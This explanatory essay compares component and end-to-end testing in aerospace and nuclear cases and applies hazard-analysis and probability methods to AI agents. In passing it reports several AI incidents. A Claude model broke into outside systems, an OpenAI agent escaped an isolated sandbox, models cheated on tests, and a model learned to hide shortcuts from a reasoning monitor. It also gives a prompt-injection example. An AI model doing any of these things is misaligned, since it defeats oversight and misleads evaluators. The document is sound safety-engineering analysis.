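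A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the primary, conventional explosives crush a plutonium core until it starts a chain reaction, and the energy from that sets off the secondary. The weapons laboratories can test nearly everything except the nuclear explosion. They crush mock cores made of substitute metals and X-ray them as they collapse. They also compress real plutonium in Nevada, in experiments designed so that no chain reaction can sustain itself. They take some weapons apart each year to look for aging, and the military launches missiles carrying warheads with the nuclear parts removed. Scientists use computer simulations to link these results, and check the simulations against records of past nuclear tests. Each year the laboratory directors report on every type of weapon and say whether they need a nuclear test to resolve a problem, and so far they have not called for one.

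The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a primary must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the secondary, and that scientists expect it to release 8. The margin is 3. If the combined uncertainty is 1.5, the margin is twice the uncertainty, and the scientists can be fairly confident. If the laboratory then replaces an old part with one made by a new process, and the uncertainty doubles to 3, the margin only equals the uncertainty, even though the expected energy hasn't changed. The method shows this loss of confidence, but like a list of failure paths, it can't include an effect that nobody has thought of.

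Scientists and officials disagree about how far the weapons can change before past test explosions no longer show whether they work. In 2007 the government chose a design for a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to have larger margins than existing warheads. Supporters argued that this would make a return to testing less likely. Critics doubted that a president or a general would trust a weapon that nobody had ever exploded. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the plan that year and concluded that certification was not yet assured. Congress cut off the funding. In 2009 JASON found that the kinds of refurbishment already in use could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2024 that the country should test new weapons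 in the real world and not rely on computer models alone.

JASON's two verdicts are consistent, since the refurbished weapons stay close to designs the laboratories exploded many times. But nobody has checked the method's overall conclusions against a nuclear explosion since 1992. Stockpile stewardship shows that a government will accept this kind of substitution. The physics behind it is strong, but the program can't show that the substitution works as convincingly as a long series of matched tests could.

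### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the 2.4-meter main mirror very precisely, but to the wrong shape. According to NASA's official investigation, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the error was ten times the permitted amount.

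Perkin-Elmer had guided the polishing with a null corrector, an optical instrument that serves as a template for the mirror. Its lens was 1.3 millimeters out of place. The mirror matched the template, so it passed its test. The company's plan, which NASA had accepted, included no independent check of the mirror, and the company never measured the spacing again after assembling the instrument.

Two other instruments showed the distortion. Perkin-Elmer had built one to imitate a perfect mirror and used the other to measure the mirror's curvature. Staff blamed the instruments because they were less precise than the main one, but investigators later found that both were easily accurate enough to detect so large an error. One was accurate to about a third of the error and the other to about a twentieth. Some employees were worried at the time, but there is no sign that they formally raised their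 concerns outside their own division.

A full-precision end-to-end test of the telescope's optics would have needed up to two more mirrors at least as large as the main one, and would have cost about as much as the optical assembly. Managers believed that both mirrors had exceeded their specifications and that a less precise test would therefore be meaningless. NASA concluded that a much less demanding test could have caught the mistake. Engineers had sent light through the assembled telescope, over an area 0.3 meters wide, to see where it came to a focus. They didn't use the results to check the mirror's shape, partly because the area seemed too small and partly because gravity was distorting the telescope as it lay on its side. Late in the project, an advisory group suggested simple tests for large errors, but managers were short of money and time and did not take the idea seriously.

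The flaw threatened as many as half of the planned observations, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993.

The managers had considered only a very expensive end-to-end test or none. But an end-to-end test that looks for gross errors doesn't need the precision of the component tests. Similarly, if the insurer from the earlier example ran 50 letters through the complete agent, it would learn almost nothing about whether the agent leaks one record in 10,000, but it would probably discover that attachments never pass through the filter.

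### Mars Polar Lander and Starliner

Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. It sent no data on the way down, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could name only a most probable cause. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 meters up, the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal a landing. The software would have stored that signal. At 40 meters, when the software began using the touchdown readings, the stored signal would have made it shut off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour).

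The legs unfolded correctly and the sensors could detect a landing. The software met its written requirements, but these didn't mention the false signals. Engineers tested the legs unfolding with the sensors connected, which might have revealed the fault, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly. They fixed the wiring but did not unfold the legs again. Data from other leg tests did contain the false signals. A separate NASA review found that the project had been underfunded by at least 30%, which helps explain why the team repeated so few tests.

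Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. It was supposed to set its clock from its Atlas V rocket, but it read the rocket's clock too early and was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it in the right orbit, and wasted fuel trying to hold its position. It could not reach the International Space Station and landed two days later. While it was in orbit, engineers searched the software for other mistakes and found one that could have made the capsule collide with its service module, the section it discards before re-entry. They sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

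John Mulholland, who managed the program at Boeing, told reporters in February 2020 that the company had tested the software in segments because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. The joint test with the rocket ended at the point where the capsule separates, about 15 minutes before the missed burn, and Mulholland said a slightly longer test would have exposed the error. NASA and Boeing's review team finished its work in July 2020 and made 80 recommendations, including a complete run of the mission before every flight with as much of the real hardware as possible. Boeing set aside $410 million, mainly to repeat the flight, and flew it again in May 2022.

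Twenty-five hours of testing costs little compared with a second flight. Some of the AI agent benchmarks described earlier take about as long, and evaluators shorten them for the same reason.

### What separates the accepted cases from the failures

| Case | Past full-scale results | Distance from a tested design | Tests of how the parts fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft evacuation | Dozens of certification trials | Usually a variant of a tested airplane | Required where a change affects them |
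| Nuclear weapons | More than 1,000 explosions | Small, but growing with each refurbishment | Extensive, short of a nuclear explosion |
| Hubble | None for this telescope | A new type of test instrument | Focus only |
| Mars Polar Lander | None for this lander | A new landing system | Leg test invalid and not repeated |
| Starliner | None | A new spacecraft | Stopped at separation from the rocket |

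The aircraft manufacturers and weapons laboratories were mostly applying results from past full tests to similar designs, while the space teams had no such results and had to predict how a new system would behave from its parts alone. Past trials matter for aircraft because they measure things that no component test could, such as how long a full cabin takes to empty when nobody aboard knows in advance which exits will open. Past results also become less useful as designs change, which is why JASON trusted refurbished warheads more than a new one, and why a 1974 trial is doubtful evidence for an airplane certified in 2018.

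In all three failures, the missing test was much smaller than a full end-to-end test. Engineers needed to measure the Hubble mirror with a second instrument and trust the result, unfold the lander's legs again with the sensors wired correctly, and run the Starliner simulation a little longer. Each check covered a point where one part relied on another. A later section explains how such connections affect the calculation when component results are combined.

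These five cases show how component tests can fail as a substitute for a full test, but not how often. Investigators write reports about lost spacecraft, but nobody investigates one that skipped a full test and worked, so there is no count of the successes. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that federal auditors who criticized NASA's testing after Hubble also acknowledged that the success of many NASA programs suggested their testing was adequate. Component testing also worked for part of Hubble itself. Perkin-Elmer checked the telescope's smaller mirror with two independent tests, and its shape was correct.

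AI developers can't quickly build a record like the one behind aircraft evacuation, and they often change their systems more than a new seating plan changes an airplane. But they can test the connections between parts much sooner. The insurer could pass the agent's real output, including spreadsheets, through the filter and on to a reviewer with a normal day's workload, and repeat the run whenever it changes the agent, the filter or the reviewer.

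## Listing the ways an AI system can fail, and judging whether the list is complete

A developer who wants to rely on component tests needs a list of failure paths to decide what to test for. Engineers have several methods for making this list, which differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from the system's parts, the harm, the way the parts control one another, or a person who wants to do damage. Each starting point exposes some failures and makes others easy to miss.

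Experience in aviation suggests that the list of possible failures deserves more attention than the tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The causes lay in the requirements, which depend on engineers anticipating the right hazards. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 are an example. A flight-control program could push the airplane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the design had not dealt with the danger of that sensor failing.

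### Working through the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and writes down how each part could fail, why, what the effect would be, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or limit the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. It covers failures caused by data, working procedures and attackers as well as by the model, and its examples of tool failures include time-outs and API changes.

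Part of the insurer's worksheet might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Confuses two customers with the same name | The draft contains the wrong person's records | Filter |
| Look-up tool | Times out and returns the previous customer's file | The draft contains the wrong person's records | Filter |
| Filter | Cannot read spreadsheets | Records leave in an attachment | Reviewer |
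| Reviewer | Approves a message without reading it | A doubtful message goes out | Nothing |
| Payment tool | Times out after paying, so the agent pays again | The customer receives the money twice | Monthly accounts |

Analysts often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A row scored 9, 3 and 8 gets 216. They can also derive a component test from each row, such as feeding the filter a few hundred spreadsheets.

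Going through every part of the system reveals the double payment, which an analyst worried about medical records might never look for. But failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) considers failures one at a time, so an analyst can list the reviewer as the backup in the filter's row without checking whether the message would ever reach the reviewer.

That is a serious weakness for AI agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 widely used software projects and examined 385 faults in detail. The faults rarely stayed within a single component. Developers had noticed and reported these faults, so the sample can't show how unnoticed failures behave.

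### Working back from the harm

A fault tree starts from one harmful event, here a customer receiving someone else's medical records. The analyst asks what would have to happen immediately before it. The analyst joins these earlier events with an AND if all of them must happen, or with an OR if any one would be enough. The analyst then repeats the question for each of these events until the events are simple enough to test or count.

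The top of the insurer's tree is an AND with three branches: the records get into an outgoing message, the filter lets it through, and no reviewer stops it. The first branch is an OR, since either the model or the look-up tool could mix up two customers. The third branch is also an OR, because a reviewer may approve the message by mistake or may never see it.

Apart from large payments, reviewers see only the messages that the filter marks as doubtful. If the filter can't read an attached spreadsheet, it finds nothing doubtful in it, so nobody reviews the message. Two events, a wrong file and an unreadable attachment, are enough to send the records out. Engineers call a combination like this, in which every event is needed to cause the failure, a minimal cut set. The worksheet listed the reviewer as the safeguard against a spreadsheet that the filter couldn't read, but the tree shows that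 there is no safeguard.

A fault tree covers only the causes of the event at its top. A tree about medical records won't include the double payment, and a harm that nobody has identified won't have a tree. Analysts also tend to fill the branches with parts that fail, so they can easily miss accidents in which every part works.

### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem, to find such accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four stages. First, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst diagrams who or what controls what, including people, teams and programs. Third, the analyst asks how each control action could become unsafe, and fourth, works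 out the scenarios in which that would happen.

A control action can be unsafe because the controller fails to take it when necessary, takes it when unnecessary, or gets its timing or duration wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing and duration could be especially hard to manage because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them.

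Suppose a married couple share a health policy and then separate. On Monday morning the wife asks the insurer to remove her husband from the policy. The insurer processes such changes overnight, which was fast enough when staff took three days to answer a letter. That afternoon the husband writes to ask for a summary of recent claims, and the insurer's AI agent replies within a minute. The look-up tool returns the right policy, the model answers accurately, and the husband is still on the filter's list of people entitled to the information. He receives his wife's medical records even though every part worked as its designers intended.

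An STPA analyst could find this problem by asking whether the action "send a reply" could happen too early, but an FMEA analyst would have no failed part to list.

STPA can also produce rules for the whole system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. Under this rule, if the insurer's next model can create encrypted archives, the insurer could not put it into service until the filter can handle them.

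STPA's weak point is the diagram. A language model may treat text in a customer's letter as an instruction, so a customer who writes "attach the file for policy 4471" could control the agent. The diagram would leave out this control because the insurer's analyst would naturally draw the letters as material for the agent to process.

### Starting from an attacker

An analyst who starts with threat modelling is much more likely to think of that letter. The analyst asks who might want to cause harm, what access they have and what they could do with it. Someone who wants a celebrity's medical records can write to the insurer, so the analyst looks at everything a letter can contain, including instructions in white text on a white page. But the analyst could easily miss the separated couple, because the husband may have meant no harm and may not have known that he was no longer entitled to an answer.

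Evaluators of advanced AI models rely heavily on threat modelling. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it looked for scenarios in which the model could give meaningful help to someone planning severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment. Google said its estimates of the resulting harm were highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

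The next steps usually follow a sequence that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes. Evaluators design proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper substitutes for the dangerous ones. They then try to get the model to do these tasks. If it succeeds, the developer holds the model back or deals with the risk before releasing it.

None of these methods produces a list that stays complete, because a new safeguard can introduce new hazards. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must then examine that system for its own failures. Similarly, if the insurer's filter logs the messages it blocks, the company has created another file of medical records.

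### Estimating what the list leaves out

Evaluators can use a record of past incidents to estimate how much is missing from a list of possible failures, which they can't tell from reading the list alone. Alan Turing devised this estimation method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the insurer has logged 200 incidents and sorted them by type, and that 24 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

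chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen once / incidents seen = 24 / 200 = 12%

This works because each of the 200 logged incidents can be treated as the next one after the other 199. For 24 of them, the type doesn't appear among the other 199. An insurer that had logged 199 incidents would therefore have had about a 12% chance of seeing a new type in the next one, and logging one more incident hardly changes that chance.

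The algebra gives the same result. Let pᵢ be the share of all incidents that belong to type i. After N incidents, the chance that the next one is of a new type is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all types. The expected number of types seen once, divided by N, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost identical. The insurer can therefore estimate the chance of a new type without knowing how many types exist.

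With only 200 incidents, the estimate is rough. If another 15 types had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the 95% range at about 5% to 19%. Still, the estimate implies that if the insurer's component tests caught no failures of a new type, their coverage would be at most about 88%, which they would reach by catching every failure of a known type.

The estimate depends on how the insurer defines a type. If it counts leaks by spreadsheet, PDF and image as three types, it will have more types seen only once than if it groups them as leaks by attachment. A company could get a reassuring figure by merging categories, so it should define its categories before counting. The estimate also gives a misspelled name the same weight as a leaked medical file, much as the count of reactor leaks gave a pinhole the same weight as an open hatch.

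Incidents that nobody notices don't enter the log. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Claude model had broken into outside systems during testing, according to the Israeli news site ynet, which cited Reuters. The incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August, despite an earlier review. Any estimate made that spring from Anthropic's records would have left it out.

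The larger problem is that the method assumes future incidents will come from the same mix as earlier ones. When the insurer installs a new model, it may introduce types of failure that could not have occurred before, which the old log cannot account for. The insurer can check for this by counting the new types in the next 50 incidents. An estimate of 12% implies roughly six, so if 15 turn up, the old log is no longer a good guide.

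Attackers break the assumption in a different way because they choose which failures occur. A weakness that ordinary customers would trigger once in a million letters can become the most common cause of incidents within a week of a fraudster discovering it. After the insurer fixes it, the fraudster looks for another weakness, and a log of accidents is little help in predicting which one.

Taxonomies such as *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* give an analyst a good first list of failure types. A taxonomy alone doesn't show how often new types appear. Measuring that rate requires a chronological log of incidents that marks each one that fitted no existing category.

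### Where a nearly complete list is possible

For some AI systems, the analyst can list nearly every failure that matters. Suppose the insurer used a model only to sort incoming letters among ten departments. Whatever happened inside the model, it could misroute a letter in only 90 ways, one for each combination of a right department and a wrong one, and the insurer could test all of them.

Developers can also restrict what a more general system can do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants set limits on pressure, temperature and flow and enforce them with separate protection systems, which is simpler than monitoring the core in detail. If the insurer's agent could reach the outside world only through one message tool, every leaked record would have to pass through that tool. The model could still misbehave for endless reasons, but the list of ways a record could get out would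 be short, as it is for leaks from a reactor containment. Physics and logistics impose similar limits on some dangerous tasks. For example, someone who wants to build a chemical weapon has to obtain the ingredients, whatever advice an AI model gives.

Restrictions of this kind can fail. The same ynet article describes an OpenAI agent that found a way onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be completely cut off. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for more than two hours. The monitor would probably have passed if tested alone. The insurer's list of exits therefore needs to include the possibility that the agent creates a new one.

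Evaluators also have better lists of harms than they used to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate threat models for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some kinds of failure now have published rates. Gray Swan, an AI security company, introduced a benchmark for reward hacking (passing a check without doing the task the check is for) after an incident in July 2026 drew attention to models exploiting flaws in their tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and several other companies' models in more than 10%.

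Naming a category of failure is progress, though one category can contain many ways to fail. Gray Swan's benchmark has 25 scenarios, but an agent in ordinary use will meet opportunities to cheat that resemble none of them.

### Three assumptions behind a reassuring test

In a paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators know enough to rule out danger. They identify three assumptions that must be true for a model's failure on a set of proxy tasks to be good evidence that it is safe.

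The evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. For misuse by people, they need to think of everything that attackers could think of. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible, though difficult when the attacker might be a government. They are much less hopeful about an AI system that acts on its own, since it might find a way to cause harm that no person has considered.

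The proxy tasks must also be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. This is the most important assumption for component tests. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent could break into a company's network, and tests whether it can write a convincing fraudulent email to an employee. A failure is reassuring only if the agent has no other way in, such as through an unprotected server.

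Finally, the evaluators must have drawn out the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives an example of evaluators falling far short. In one set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A model can also learn skills from what it reads during a task. If it is partly competent at several component skills, it might acquire the missing ones while doing the task, so separate tests of each skill could all wrongly suggest that it couldn't complete the whole task.

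A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Google's Argon model was much more aware of being evaluated than earlier versions, and that the evidence on how much this affected its results was mixed.

Poor elicitation can spoil both kinds of test, so it is not a reason to prefer either. The other two assumptions favor end-to-end tests, because an agent free to choose its own route may take one the evaluators never listed, and they will see it happen.

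Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a model is able to do but can't set an upper limit on it. They want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and to halt development if these are inadequate. Google's report on Argon does include a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control.

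Their argument is weaker in the insurer's case. If every message has to pass through one tool, the insurer can test that tool without knowing everything the model can do. It would still have to account for a model that could disguise records so that the filter didn't recognize them.

### Reliability engineering and general AI

Engineers who build highly reliable devices rely on more than a list of possible failures. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, describes their methods in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* They know exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. Their models relate the tolerances of each component to the performance of the whole device, and include the probability and consequences of component failures. They design their tests to produce large amounts of data to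 compare with the models, because a mismatch can reveal an effect nobody had thought of.

Even after all this, Byrnes writes, nobody really counts on a device until it has been through realistic full-scale tests. He mentions one exception, equipment that some of his former colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the equipment for heat and radiation but not in the place where it would operate, and it worked the first time. In effect, they replaced the end-to-end test with partial tests and a very good understanding of the device.

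Byrnes thinks nobody has anything like this understanding of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future kind of AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He imagines an AGI that starts and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could specify what it should do on a given day, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Specifying only what it must not do wouldn't solve the problem, he argues, because nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law" to an engineer's standard, and a capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions.

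One reader suggested using Leveson's methods, which don't require a description of everything the system does. The developer specifies the outcomes to avoid and the conditions in which they could happen. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, the design should prevent the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. This partly answers Byrnes because it shortens the list. But someone still has to recognize the dangerous conditions in advance, which is difficult for a system that keeps doing new things.

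Another reader objected that Byrnes was judging robust engineering by far too broad a task. Developers could aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. The reader compared this to safety engineering for cars, which is worth doing even though it doesn't solve every problem cars cause.

Byrnes compared this to a plan for making vehicles safe on a dry, warm, indoor track at less than 10 kilometers per hour. That would be better than nothing, but a car that is 99.99% reliable on the track might be 10% reliable, or completely unreliable, at high speed in cold rain. He insisted that his objection had nothing to do with the complexity of large systems, since a change in conditions can make even a single car fail. He accepted that language models can become very reliable at a specific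 task in a specific situation. But they sometimes go badly wrong in strange ones, and he pointed out that after years of work nobody had made a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules.

Which side is right depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble those of the test, and the developer of a narrow system can check that. The insurer can compare this month's letters with the ones in its filter test, and add new kinds of letter to the test as they appear. As long as the letters match, a highly reliable filter is valuable and its test is good evidence. Nobody can make that comparison for an agent that will spend years on tasks its developers can't yet describe, and Byrnes has the better argument in that case.

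In a related criticism, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI companies' arguments for the safety of their current models rest mainly on the developer having found no problems by the time of release. Aircraft engineers run tests, such as checking what happens when birds hit an engine, but they trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce known hazards. An AI developer who starts listing hazards only when the model is finished can no longer design any of them out.

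### A training error at Google

In October 2026 Google described a failure of a kind its researchers already knew to avoid. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. A model penalized in training for what it writes there may learn to cheat without mentioning it, so Google's policy is to avoid training models directly against its monitors.

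*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning by mistake. Over the course of training, language about such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, according to the passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

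A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and catches every shortcut mentioned there would catch 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start of training, but only 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, about four times as many would get past the monitor. Yet a component test using a fixed set of reasoning with planted shortcuts would give the monitor a perfect score both times, because the monitor itself would not have changed.

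A good list of failure paths would have included this one, and Google's policy shows that the company had thought of it. But the people running the training didn't know the path was open in their own system. The insurer could be in the same position if it listed "filter can't read attachments", fixed the problem, and then lost the fix in a software update.

Google measured the change by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions. The insurer can similarly check a random sample of the messages its agent has sent to see who received whose records, including messages where neither the filter nor the agent's reasoning showed any sign of trouble.

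## Calculating what component results say about the whole system

Once the insurer has listed its agent's failure paths and measured the error rates of the parts on each one, it still needs an error rate for the whole agent. Engineers often multiply the parts' rates, but this is correct only if the parts fail independently, meaning that a failure in one part doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Without independence, the component results still limit the whole agent's error rate to a range, which is sometimes narrow enough to use.

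### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has three steps, and an agent completes them 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it completes all three is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Now imagine 100 runs in which the agent attempts every step. It fails the first step in 10 runs, the second in 20 and the third in 50. If no run contains more than one failure, 80 runs fail and only 20 succeed. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 50 runs that fail the third step include all the other failures, and 50 runs succeed. The true figure could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. For n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

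max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit helps an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability. A step is necessary if there is no way to complete the whole task without it. If an agent completes a necessary step 2% of the time, it completes the whole task at most 2% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. Establishing a rate this low takes many attempts, because an agent with a true success rate of about 6% could still fail 50 independent attempts in a row.

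The lower limit is much less helpful, especially for long tasks:

| Steps, each completed 95% of the time | Lowest possible result | Result if independent | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

An agent that does well on each of 20 steps might complete the whole task nearly always or never, so success on every step is only weak evidence that it can complete the task. Consistent failure on one necessary step is strong evidence that it can't.

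The chance of completing the task exactly equals the chance of completing step one, times the chance of completing step two after succeeding at step one, and so on. But the evaluator has to measure each chance with the agent continuing from its own earlier work. A later section covers estimates that use milestones within a full run.

### Retries, recovery and other routes

A step that looks like a firm limit in a test with one attempt may not be one in practice. If the agent can try the third step three times, and the tries are independent, its chance of completing that step rises to:

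1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875

The chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.36 to 0.63. Even a step that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A test of a dangerous ability should therefore allow as many attempts as a real attacker would get.

Retries may help much less than this. An agent that succeeds half the time may be failing at random, or it may always succeed on half the cases and never on the others, in which case three tries still give 50%. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some wrong answers on a set of 46 difficult science questions. Each model gave those answers consistently, so asking again would seldom have helped. But an agent that reads an error message and changes its approach may do better on the second try than on the first,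 and 0.875 would then be too low.

Similarly, if the agent notices and repairs half its failures at the second step, its success rate there rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A test that scores only the first attempt doesn't measure this improvement.

A second route can remove the limit. If the agent could replace the third step with another method that works 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two works is 70% if they are independent, and between 50% and 90% if we don't know whether they are. The evaluator can calculate this only for routes that someone has listed.

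### Layers of protection

With protective layers, harm gets through only if every layer misses it. Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful messages would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if their misses were independent. If they all miss the same messages, they together miss 10%, the same as one filter. Testing the filters separately therefore guarantees only that the combined miss rate is no higher than the lowest individual rate.

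Multiplying the filters' miss rates gives the wrong answer if even one kind of message gets past all of them. Suppose 5% of the harmful messages are spreadsheets that none of the filters can read, and the filters' misses are independent on all other messages. Each filter misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the readable messages. Together the three miss every spreadsheet and almost none of the readable messages, for a total of about 5%. That is 50 times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying, even though each filter's individual miss rate is still 10%.

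Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies miss rates to argue that a mediocre AI system can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, together they miss 8%, provided their errors are independent. If the errors are not independent, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and at 20% the AI adds nothing. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI uncritically.

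Deference can lead to more missed hazards than correlation alone. If the researcher relaxes because the AI is also watching for hazards, and starts to miss 50% of them, the pair could miss as many as 40%. That would be twice the 20% that the researcher missed when working without AI, a figure that no longer applies once the researcher's attention drops.

Engineers call one cause that makes several parts fail together a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model, which a risk-assessment handbook from the NRC describes. The model divides each part's failure rate Q in two:

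Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first term covers failures of one part alone, and the second covers failures that disable every part at once. For three filters, this gives approximately:

joint miss rate = ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

If each of the three filters misses 10% of harmful messages and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, about 1.1% of harmful messages get past all three (0.07% through independent misses and 1% through the common cause). That is almost eleven times the 0.1% that would get through if the filters were fully independent. Adding a fourth filter of the same kind would barely change the total, because the 1% from the common cause would remain. The insurer would gain more by finding that cause.

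The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every part. The NRC's risk models use a more detailed method, based on counts of failure events that disabled exactly one part, exactly two, and so on. An AI developer can collect similar counts with little effort by sending the same test messages through every filter and recording which ones each filter misses. Testing each filter on different messages takes about as much work but gives no information about joint failures.

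### Three sensors and a billion hours of driving

If independence holds, it can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua made this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), written at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They proposed a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Testing that directly would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a car that averages one fatality per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without any.

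Their alternative for the car's sensing was to build three subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. The car then overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems overlook it. They didn't assume complete independence. They assumed that for any two subsystems:

chance that both are wrong ≤ c × chance the first is wrong × chance the second is wrong

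If the subsystems fail independently, c = 1, and a larger c allows for some tendency to fail together. If each subsystem overlooks a danger with probability at most p, the majority overlooks it with probability at most 3cp², because any of three pairs could overlook it together. False alarms can also be dangerous, since the car may brake hard in front of another vehicle. Including them doubles the bound to 6cp².

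With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues concluded that about 100,000 hours of data, instead of a billion, could be enough to check each subsystem.

They expected a small c for physical reasons. Radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But they argued that in such weather a camera would tend to miss real objects, while lidar would tend to report objects that weren't there.

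The method's weak point is that nobody can check c with so little data. At the required error rate, two independent subsystems would be wrong together about once in six billion hours, and confirming that rate would take more driving than the method was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli had already raised this objection at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that when programs must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written ones fail independently.

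A moderate error in c has a limited effect on the amount of testing needed, which grows only with the square root of c. If c were 100, each subsystem would need ten times as much data, which is still under a million hours. But if two subsystems always failed together, c would be about 77,000, and the benefit would disappear.

### Programs that failed together

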